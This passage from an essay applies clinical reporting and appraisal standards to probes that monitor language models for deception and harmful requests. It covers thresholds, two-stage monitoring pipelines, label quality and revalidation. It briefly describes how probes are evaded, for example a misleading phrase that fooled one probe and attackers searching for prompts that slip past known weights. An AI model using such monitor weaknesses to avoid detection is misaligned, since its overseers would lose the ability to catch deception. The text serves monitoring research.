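The weight *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the value of one detection. One way to find *w* is to ask a doctor how many biopsies would be acceptable to find one cancer. If the answer is 10, the doctor would biopsy any patient with at least a 10% probability of cancer, and *w* is the corresponding odds, 1/9.

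The equivalent question for the developer is how many transcripts the team would read to find one lie. If the answer is 100, *w* is 1/99. Per 100,000 transcripts, the probe then has a net benefit of 36 − 999/99, or 26. This is as good as finding 26 lies with no false alarms. Flagging everything finds all 100 lies but also flags 99,900 honest transcripts, so its net benefit is 100 − 99,900/99, or −909. Flagging nothing scores 0. The best option changes with the number of transcripts the team is willing to read:

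| Transcripts the team would read per lie | Probe | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −17 | −5,158 | 0 |
| 100 | 26 | −909 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 50 | 0 |

Using the probe is the best of the three options if the team is willing to read between about 29 and 1,500 transcripts to find one lie. Below that range, it is better to switch the probe off, and above it, to read everything. A probe may also be worth using to select transcripts for review but not to block replies automatically, because wrongly blocking a reply does more harm than an unnecessary review.

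A decision curve plots net benefit against the probability at which someone would act, so readers with different priorities can each check the net benefit at the probability that suits them. For a probe that outputs probabilities, the alarm threshold changes with that probability. The probe's outputs therefore have to be calibrated for the prevalence in use, and a badly calibrated probe can do worse than no probe despite a good AUROC. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to pick the threshold. The team should decide how many reviews a detection is worth before checking whether the probe helps.

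Weighing missed detections against false alarms is harder for deception than for cancer, because deception ranges from trivial excuses to sabotage, and nobody can say with confidence what catching the worst kind is worth. Developers still set these weights when they choose a threshold, if only implicitly. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

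### When the probe only passes cases on

If an alarm only sends the transcript to a language model for a closer look, a false alarm costs a fraction of a cent and takes none of a reviewer's time. The weight *w* becomes much smaller, so the best threshold is much looser.

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the probe catches 70% of lies at a false positive rate of 5%, roughly what the linear probe achieved on Llama-2. Among 100,000 transcripts, it sends the language model 70 lies and 4,995 honest transcripts, about 5% of the traffic. Suppose also that the language model confirms 90% of the lies it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the honest transcripts as lies. These last two rates are invented.

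| Per 100,000 transcripts | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, strict threshold | 36 | 999 | 3.5% |
| Loose probe, then language model | 63 | 100 | 39% |

The calculation multiplies the two stages' detection rates and their false positive rates, which is valid only if the stages make mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, warns that two stages built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. If the language model repeated every mistake of the probe, it would add nothing, and only 1.4% of the alarms would be real. The developer should therefore measure the language model's error rates on the transcripts that the probe passes on, because they may be much lower on ordinary transcripts.

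Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one trigger an alarm directly, and only those in between go to the language model. This costs about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every request. However, the language model never checks requests above the upper threshold, so that threshold needs the same strict limit on false alarms as a probe working alone.

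For a first stage, the figure to report is the true positive rate at the share of traffic that the second stage can check. The AgentDecept probe looks poor as a final alarm because it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts at 1%, but it might be a good filter because it caught all 37 at 5% per turn. A looser threshold doesn't make every probe a good filter. On Llama-3, the linear probe caught none of the SAA attacks even at 5%, so a second stage that only checks flagged traffic would have missed them all.

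## Which clinical reporting standards should apply

A reader can judge a probe only from what its developer reports. An AUROC of 0.95 is good evidence if the developer fixed the layer in advance, but much weaker if the developer tried all 32 layers on the test transcripts and kept the best. Clinical researchers have the same problem with prediction models and have written two documents to address it. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what to report about a model. PROBAST+AI is a set of questions for judging how well researchers built a model and how far to trust its reported performance.

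### A checklist and an appraisal tool

TRIPOD+AI replaced a 2015 checklist written mainly for regression models. It has 27 items, some with several parts, for 52 entries in all. Collins and colleagues took 65 candidate items from older guidelines and the literature and put them through a two-round Delphi survey, in which experts rate items anonymously and see the group's ratings before rating again. The first round had 170 participants from 22 countries, and the second had 200 from 27. The organisers dropped, merged or reworded items that fewer than 70% of the first group thought worth including. Twenty-eight people then met to discuss and vote on 17 items, most of them new or reworded.

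*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for the appraisal tool, with three survey rounds and an 80% threshold. The tool has 34 questions in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Of these questions, 16 are about developing the model and 18 are about evaluating it. The appraiser answers each with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" or "not applicable", then rates the concern about each domain as low, high or unclear. A single "no" doesn't require a rating of high concern, because the appraiser judges how much it matters.

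The ratings cover three things. Quality is how well the researchers built the model. Risk of bias is the chance that the reported performance differs systematically from the true performance. Applicability is how well the data, predictors and outcome match the appraiser's own intended use. A probe's reported AUROC can be accurate or inflated regardless of how well the probe was built. Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision. A small test set gives a wide confidence interval, but not necessarily a biased estimate.

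Suppose a developer writes, "We trained a probe at each of 32 layers, scored them all on the 60 test transcripts and report the best." This satisfies the TRIPOD+AI item on model building because it explains how the developer chose the probe. An appraiser using PROBAST+AI would rate the risk of bias as high because the developer used the test data to make that choice. Without the sentence, the appraiser would have had to answer "no information". Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2021), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, planned the two documents together because nobody can judge a study's bias without knowing what its researchers did.

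### A separate standard for language models

*The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2024) covers medical uses of language models, such as summarising records and answering patients' questions. It might seem the natural choice for probes because they read language models, but much of its new material concerns prompts, fine-tuning and how to evaluate free text, which may contain invented facts or omit important ones. It has 19 items with 50 parts, of which 32 apply to every study and the rest depend on the task and design. An expert panel is meant to meet every three months to consider revisions.

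A probe returns one number, which is always the same for the same activations. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) notes, in a survey of radiology research, that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. TRIPOD+AI therefore fits the probe itself better than TRIPOD-LLM does. TRIPOD-LLM is still useful if a language model wrote the transcripts, assigned the labels or reviews the alarms. In those cases, the developer should report the model's version, prompt and sampling settings.

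### Sorting the items

The table sorts the main items in TRIPOD+AI by how much they must change for a probe. Item numbers are from the checklist.

| | Clinical item | Equivalent for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Sources and dates of training and evaluation data (5) | The same |
| Unchanged | Reasons for the sample size (10) | The same |
| Unchanged | Division of the data, model building, tuning and internal validation (12a, 12c) | The same, including every layer, pooling method and penalty the developer tried |
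| Unchanged | Corrections for class imbalance (13), choice of threshold (15) | The same |
| Unchanged | Differences between training and evaluation data (16) | The same |
| Unchanged | Discrimination and calibration, with confidence intervals (12e, 23a) | The same |
| Unchanged | Full model (22), protocol, data and code (18c–f) | The same |
| Translated | Target population and place in patient care (3b) | The traffic the probe will monitor, and what happens after an alarm |
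| Translated | Participants: setting, eligibility, treatments, numbers at each stage (6, 20) | Transcripts: the model that generated them, its prompts and safety training, and how many the developer discarded and why |
| Translated | Predictors (9a, 9b) | Version of the monitored model, layer, token and pooling |
| Translated | Outcome and its assessors (8) | Labelling protocol: definition, labellers, what they could see, and their agreement |
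| Translated | Data preparation and missing data (7, 11) | Standardisation, truncated texts, and transcripts without a clear label |
| Translated | Differences between hospitals (12d, 23b) | Differences between scenarios and source datasets |
| Translated | Fairness and performance in social groups (14, 23a) | Detection by attack family and kind of lie, and false alarms by language and user group |
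| Dropped | Health inequalities (3c), patient and public involvement (19) | None |
| Dropped | Judgement in measuring predictors (9c) | None, because software computes the activations |
| Usually dropped | Time horizon (part of 8a) | Needed only if the probe predicts later behaviour |
| Usually dropped | Ethics approval and consent (17) | Needed if the transcripts come from real users |

The translated items take the most work because a vague answer can look complete. Reporting "activations from the middle of the network" is like listing "blood pressure" in a clinical paper without saying when or how it was measured. A usable entry for the 300 transcripts would name the exact model release, the layer and the point within it, the tokens included, how the developer combined their activations, and the averages and standard deviations used to scale each coordinate. Another team could reproduce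 every score with these details and the 4,097 fitted numbers.

TRIPOD+AI has no item for reporting whether a model beats a word-count classifier, whether it still works on minimal pairs, or how it performs against people trying to evade it. These checks matter a great deal for probes. A developer could follow the checklist exactly and still leave out the best evidence on whether a probe relies on shortcuts. The items on performance and limitations are the obvious places to add that evidence.

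### Appraising a published probe

The probe that McKenzie and colleagues built for high-stakes conversations is a good test case because they describe their methods in detail. A PROBAST+AI appraisal begins with the appraiser's intended use. Suppose a company runs Llama-3.3-70B as a chat assistant and wants to use the researchers' attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, to choose which conversations a second model should read.

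The first three domains have the same questions for development and evaluation. In every row, the answer here is also the same for both.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate data sources | Probably yes | GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 varied training messages, and the six test sets come from elsewhere |
| Appropriate design | Probably yes | Equal class sizes distort probabilities but don't bias the AUROC |
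| Representative data after exclusions | No | The researchers removed texts with middling stakes or uncertain labels |
| Predictors defined alike for all texts | Yes | The probe always reads layer 31 of 80 |
| Preprocessing alike for all texts | Probably yes | The same formula combines the tokens of every text |
| Predictors measured without knowledge of the label | Yes | The model computes the activations from the text alone |
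| Predictors available at the time of use | Yes | The assistant computes them anyway |
| Outcome defined and assessed appropriately | Probably no | GPT-4o's labelling prompt contained no definition of "high-stakes" |
| Outcome assessed alike for all texts | Yes | GPT-4o received the same labelling prompt for training and test texts |
| Outcome assessed without predictor data | No | GPT-4o read the same text that produced the activations |
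| Suitable interval between predictors and outcome | Not applicable | The label describes the text, not a later event |

The questions about analysis differ between the two parts.

| Part | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Reasonable sample size | Probably yes | The researchers measured performance at several training sizes |
| Development | Predictors handled appropriately | Yes | The probe uses activations as numbers, not as categories |
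| Development | Missing data handled appropriately | Not applicable | Every text has a full set of activations |
| Development | Recalibration after balancing | Probably no | The training texts came in pairs, and nobody adjusted the probabilities for real traffic |
| Development | Protection against overfitting | Yes | The researchers used early stopping and chose the layer by cross-validation |
| Evaluation | More than performance on training data | Yes | There are six outside datasets |
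| Evaluation | Reasonable sample size | Probably yes | Five test sets have 540 to 2,984 texts, but one has only 86 |
| Evaluation | Missing data handled appropriately | Not applicable | As above |
| Evaluation | Test data free of artificial balancing | No | The researchers made each test set half high-stakes |
| Evaluation | No leakage | Probably yes | They kept development texts out of the test sets |
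| Evaluation | All steps repeated during resampling | Not applicable | The main results come from outside data, not resampling |
| Evaluation | Appropriate performance measures | Probably yes | They report AUROC, detection at a 1% false positive rate and calibration curves, but not net benefit |

The exclusions are the most serious problem. GPT-4o rated each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7, which are presumably the hardest to classify. They also discarded texts for which GPT-4o reported low confidence, but the paper gives the cut-off for the test sets as 8 in one place and 6 in another. It describes the original samples only as roughly 1,000 to 4,000 texts per dataset, so readers can't work out what share of ordinary texts the filter removed. A TRIPOD+AI flow diagram would have shown this.

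The question about whether the outcome was assessed without knowledge of predictor data needs interpretation for probes. In medicine, a doctor who knows a patient's test result may let it influence the diagnosis, which makes the test look better than it is. A labeller has to read a conversation to judge whether it is high-stakes, but must not see the probe's score. For deception, a labeller can also use evidence that the probe never receives, such as a record of what an agent did.

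A greater danger is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and humans checked only a small sample of its labels. The paper's main contributors labelled 20 texts from each test set, with two people reading each text. The two people agreed on 85% of the medical reports but only 58% of the prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection meant to provoke harmful replies. The prompts with low agreement often required cultural knowledge. Another appraiser might answer "probably yes" to the question about the outcome, because GPT-4o agreed with the human labellers more often than they agreed with each other.

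The error bars understate the uncertainty about how the probe would do on new texts. They come from training each probe three times with different random seeds, so they omit the uncertainty from the limited number of test texts. On the test set of 86 conversations, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.07 around an AUROC of 0.90. Detection at a 1% false positive rate is even less certain. That set has 43 low-stakes conversations, so a single false alarm exceeds 1%, and the threshold has to lie above all 43 scores. In three other test sets, the threshold depends on the three or four highest-scoring low-stakes texts. Under PROBAST+AI, this is imprecision rather than bias, but the error bars still fall short of the TRIPOD+AI item on confidence intervals.

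Given these answers, concern about the quality of development is high because the researchers left ambiguous texts out of the training data and gave GPT-4o no definition of high stakes. The risk of bias in the AUROC is also high, since removing ambiguous texts and using one labeller throughout would both tend to raise it. Concern about applicability is high for this company because the test sets include medical reports and social-media posts but no traffic from its own assistant. The AUROC may still be accurate, and the company could check by labelling a few hundred of its own conversations, including ambiguous ones.

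McKenzie and colleagues reported their work much better than these ratings might suggest. They released their code and data, printed the labelling prompts, and described the weaknesses of their labels. Most of the critical answers above rely on facts that less careful researchers would have left out. Readers who compare papers by counting "no" answers would therefore penalise openness, unless they also counted "no information" as a fault.

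### The argument for borrowing

The case for using these clinical standards has three premises:

1. A probe is the same kind of statistical object as a clinical prediction model.
2. Probe studies fail in the same ways as clinical prediction studies.
3. Reporting and appraisal standards reduce those failures.

If all three are true, probe developers should adopt the standards.

The 2021 protocol for TRIPOD+AI defines a prediction model as any combination of two or more predictors that gives an individual's probability of having or developing a health outcome. A probe fits this definition except for the word "health". But with thousands of inputs, it resembles software that reads a scan more than a formula based on age and blood pressure. The protocol left studies of such software to another guideline, STARD-AI, unless researchers combine the image measurements with other predictors. A developer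 who treats the probe purely as a yes-or-no test could reasonably follow STARD-AI, but TRIPOD+AI fits better when the developer trains the probe and reports probabilities.

There is good evidence that clinical prediction models and probes can fail in similar ways. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex, weight and other patient characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The network had relied on shortcuts, much as a deception probe may rely on the instruction to lie.

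Medical labels can be doubtful too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. The median kappa between pairs was 0.59. Clinical papers tend to report the same measures as probe papers. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, extracted an AUROC from 64 of them, but only 38 reported calibration and three a prospective evaluation.

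Evasion by attackers and the lack of confirmed cases of strategic deception are important problems for probes, but neither has a close clinical counterpart. The clinical standards therefore cover most of the ways a probe study can go wrong, but not the ones that matter most for strategic deception.

### Whether the standards have worked in medicine

The weakest premise is that standards reduce failures. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared 32 articles published in leading medical journals before the 2015 checklist with 38 published afterwards. On average, articles reported 74% of the checklist items before and 76% after, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4 to 7 percentage points. Reporting improved for 16 items and worsened for 17. Articles that cited TRIPOD reported no more items than the others, and neither did articles in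 journals that required it.

Methods did improve over the same period. The share of articles that reported calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share that used decision curves or another measure of clinical usefulness rose from 6% to 21%. TRIPOD may have contributed, since it came with a long explanatory paper on good methods. But statisticians had been recommending these methods for years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from other influences.

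Later reviews also found poor reporting. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, found a median adherence of 41% among 62 cancer studies. In *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, adherence was 44% in 2011–2015 and 47% in 2016–2020. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) reports average adherence of 38% for conventional models and 28% for machine learning models, but it scored the latter on the newer, longer checklist.

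TRIPOD+AI is recent, and early evidence of its effect covers only abstracts. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (2025) checked 522 abstracts on prediction models in orthopaedic surgery, from the 18 months before and after the guideline's publication. None met all four criteria examined. Nearly all named a performance measure in both periods. However, a later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), reports that fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval and that this share did not rise.

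Adherence is higher in some fields. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* (2026) reports median adherence of 74% across 19 studies. Reviewers differ in how strictly they score, which may explain part of the variation between reviews. Studies can also score well overall while omitting major items. In *Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction* (2026), overall adherence was also 74%, yet none of the studies reported a sample-size calculation, how they handled missing data, or whether outcome assessors were blinded.

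So there is little evidence that publishing a checklist makes researchers report more, and none of these reviews could show that it improves models. The argument for borrowing still works if we replace its third premise with a more modest one, that complete reports let other people check and reuse a model. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* (2020) could test only 24 of 131 published models for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, because of poor reporting and because the available datasets lacked some of the predictors. Dhiman and colleagues found that only 10 of their 62 cancer studies gave enough information for anyone else to apply the model.

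Complete reporting is easier for a probe than for most clinical models, because the probe's weights take up only a few kilobytes and synthetic transcripts raise fewer privacy concerns than patient records. The main risk is that an attacker who has the weights of a deployed probe can search for prompts that evade it. TRIPOD+AI lets researchers state restrictions on access to a model, so a developer could publish the methods and results but give the weights only to independent evaluators.

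### Objections to the analogy

Clinical populations vary, which weakens the objection that clinical standards assume a fixed population of patients whereas developers invent their transcripts. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model for predicting deaths from covid-19 had a pooled AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

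A hospital's patients exist whether or not anyone studies them, so a researcher can take a random sample. For harmful requests, a developer can similarly sample the traffic of a named product in a named month. For deliberate deception by a model, no such population is available to sample. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should state when they can't supply an item, so a developer studying deception should write that the target population is unknown, which is more informative than describing 150 role-plays as a sample of real lies.

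The objection about attackers is stronger. A probe's detection rate can fall sharply as soon as attackers learn what it misses, and a confidence interval from last month's attacks doesn't account for this. A clinical model can also change the outcomes it predicts, because doctors treat the patients it identifies as high-risk and so prevent some of the predicted deaths, but nobody is searching for inputs that defeat it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that probes are vulnerable to targeted attacks and tested theirs on about 100 difficult prompts written by hand, including one in which the phrase "responsible money laundering" misled the probe.

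Clinical reporting standards don't cover adversarial attacks, so probe developers need to add an item on them. It should include who attacked the probe, what they knew about it, how many attempts they made, and how often they succeeded. Developers should still report the clinical items, because an attacker's success rate means little without the probe's threshold and false positive rate.

People may also fill in checklists without thinking, and the clinical evidence supports this worry. Making the checklist compulsory did not measurably improve articles, and the cardiac studies scored well while omitting essential details. Collins and colleagues recommend using TRIPOD+AI early in the writing process. Developers can reduce the risk further by reading the checklist before collecting data, since it's too late to plan a blinded labelling protocol once the labels exist. Reviewers can ask for the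 passage or line of code behind each entry and ignore the total score. Machine-learning researchers also have an advantage here, because reviewers can rerun much of a probe study from its code, including the split, the choice of layer and the shuffled-label test.

### When the monitored model changes

The most practical objection is that clinical-style validation is too slow to finish before developers replace the monitored model, which they do within months. Van Calster and colleagues argue that clinical models have the same problem on a longer timescale. They say no model is ever simply "validated", because patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. Every model is therefore valid for only a limited period, which is usually not stated.

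Switching to a new language model is mainly a change of measurement, because the same text produces different activations. Van Calster and colleagues note that more careful measurement can make a clinical model perform worse, because its weights were fitted to the old measurements. Similarly, a probe trained on one language model might perform worse on a more capable successor, even if the successor represents deception more clearly.

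Clinical experience also suggests checking first whether predicted probabilities still match actual outcomes. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across more than 300,000 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no consistent decline. Models of kidney injury trained on American patients from 2003 behaved similarly over the next nine years. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update could therefore miss a large shift in the scores, which would make both the probabilities and the alarm threshold wrong.

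PROBAST+AI distinguishes between testing an existing model on new data, which needs only the questions about evaluation, and altering the model, which needs the questions about development as well. For probes, this gives the following rules:

| What changed | Questions that apply | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the traffic | Evaluation | Reset the threshold on recent traffic and label a new sample |
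| The monitored model, with the old probe weights kept | Evaluation | Run the frozen probe on the new activations, and check the threshold and calibration as well as the AUROC |
| The monitored model, with the probe retrained | Development and evaluation | Choose the layer and penalty again, and treat the result as a new probe |
| The definition of a positive | Development and evaluation | Relabel the old transcripts before training or testing |

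McKenzie and colleagues retrained their probe for two smaller models and chose a new layer for each. The mean AUROC fell by no more than 0.03. This is evidence that the training method works on several models, but each probe still needs its own threshold and evaluation.

Revalidating a probe for harmful requests can be quick if the developer keeps the old test set, because they can run the same texts through the old and new models and compare the scores text by text. Both probes are then tested on the same easy and hard cases, so the estimated difference between their AUROCs is usually more precise than it would be with two separate test sets. For deception, the developer needs new transcripts from the new model, and collecting and labelling them will usually take longer than the rest of the revalidation.

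Van Calster and colleagues also criticise the habit of declaring a model validated because its AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8, a criterion they say has no scientific basis. They question journals' demands for an external validation in every paper on a new model, which may encourage researchers to report one favourable setting. Collins and colleagues add in their guide to evaluating prediction models that readers may mistake "validated" for approval to use a model in practice. Instead of calling a probe validated, its developer can report the AUROC and its interval, the version of the monitored model, the source of the transcripts and the month of the test.
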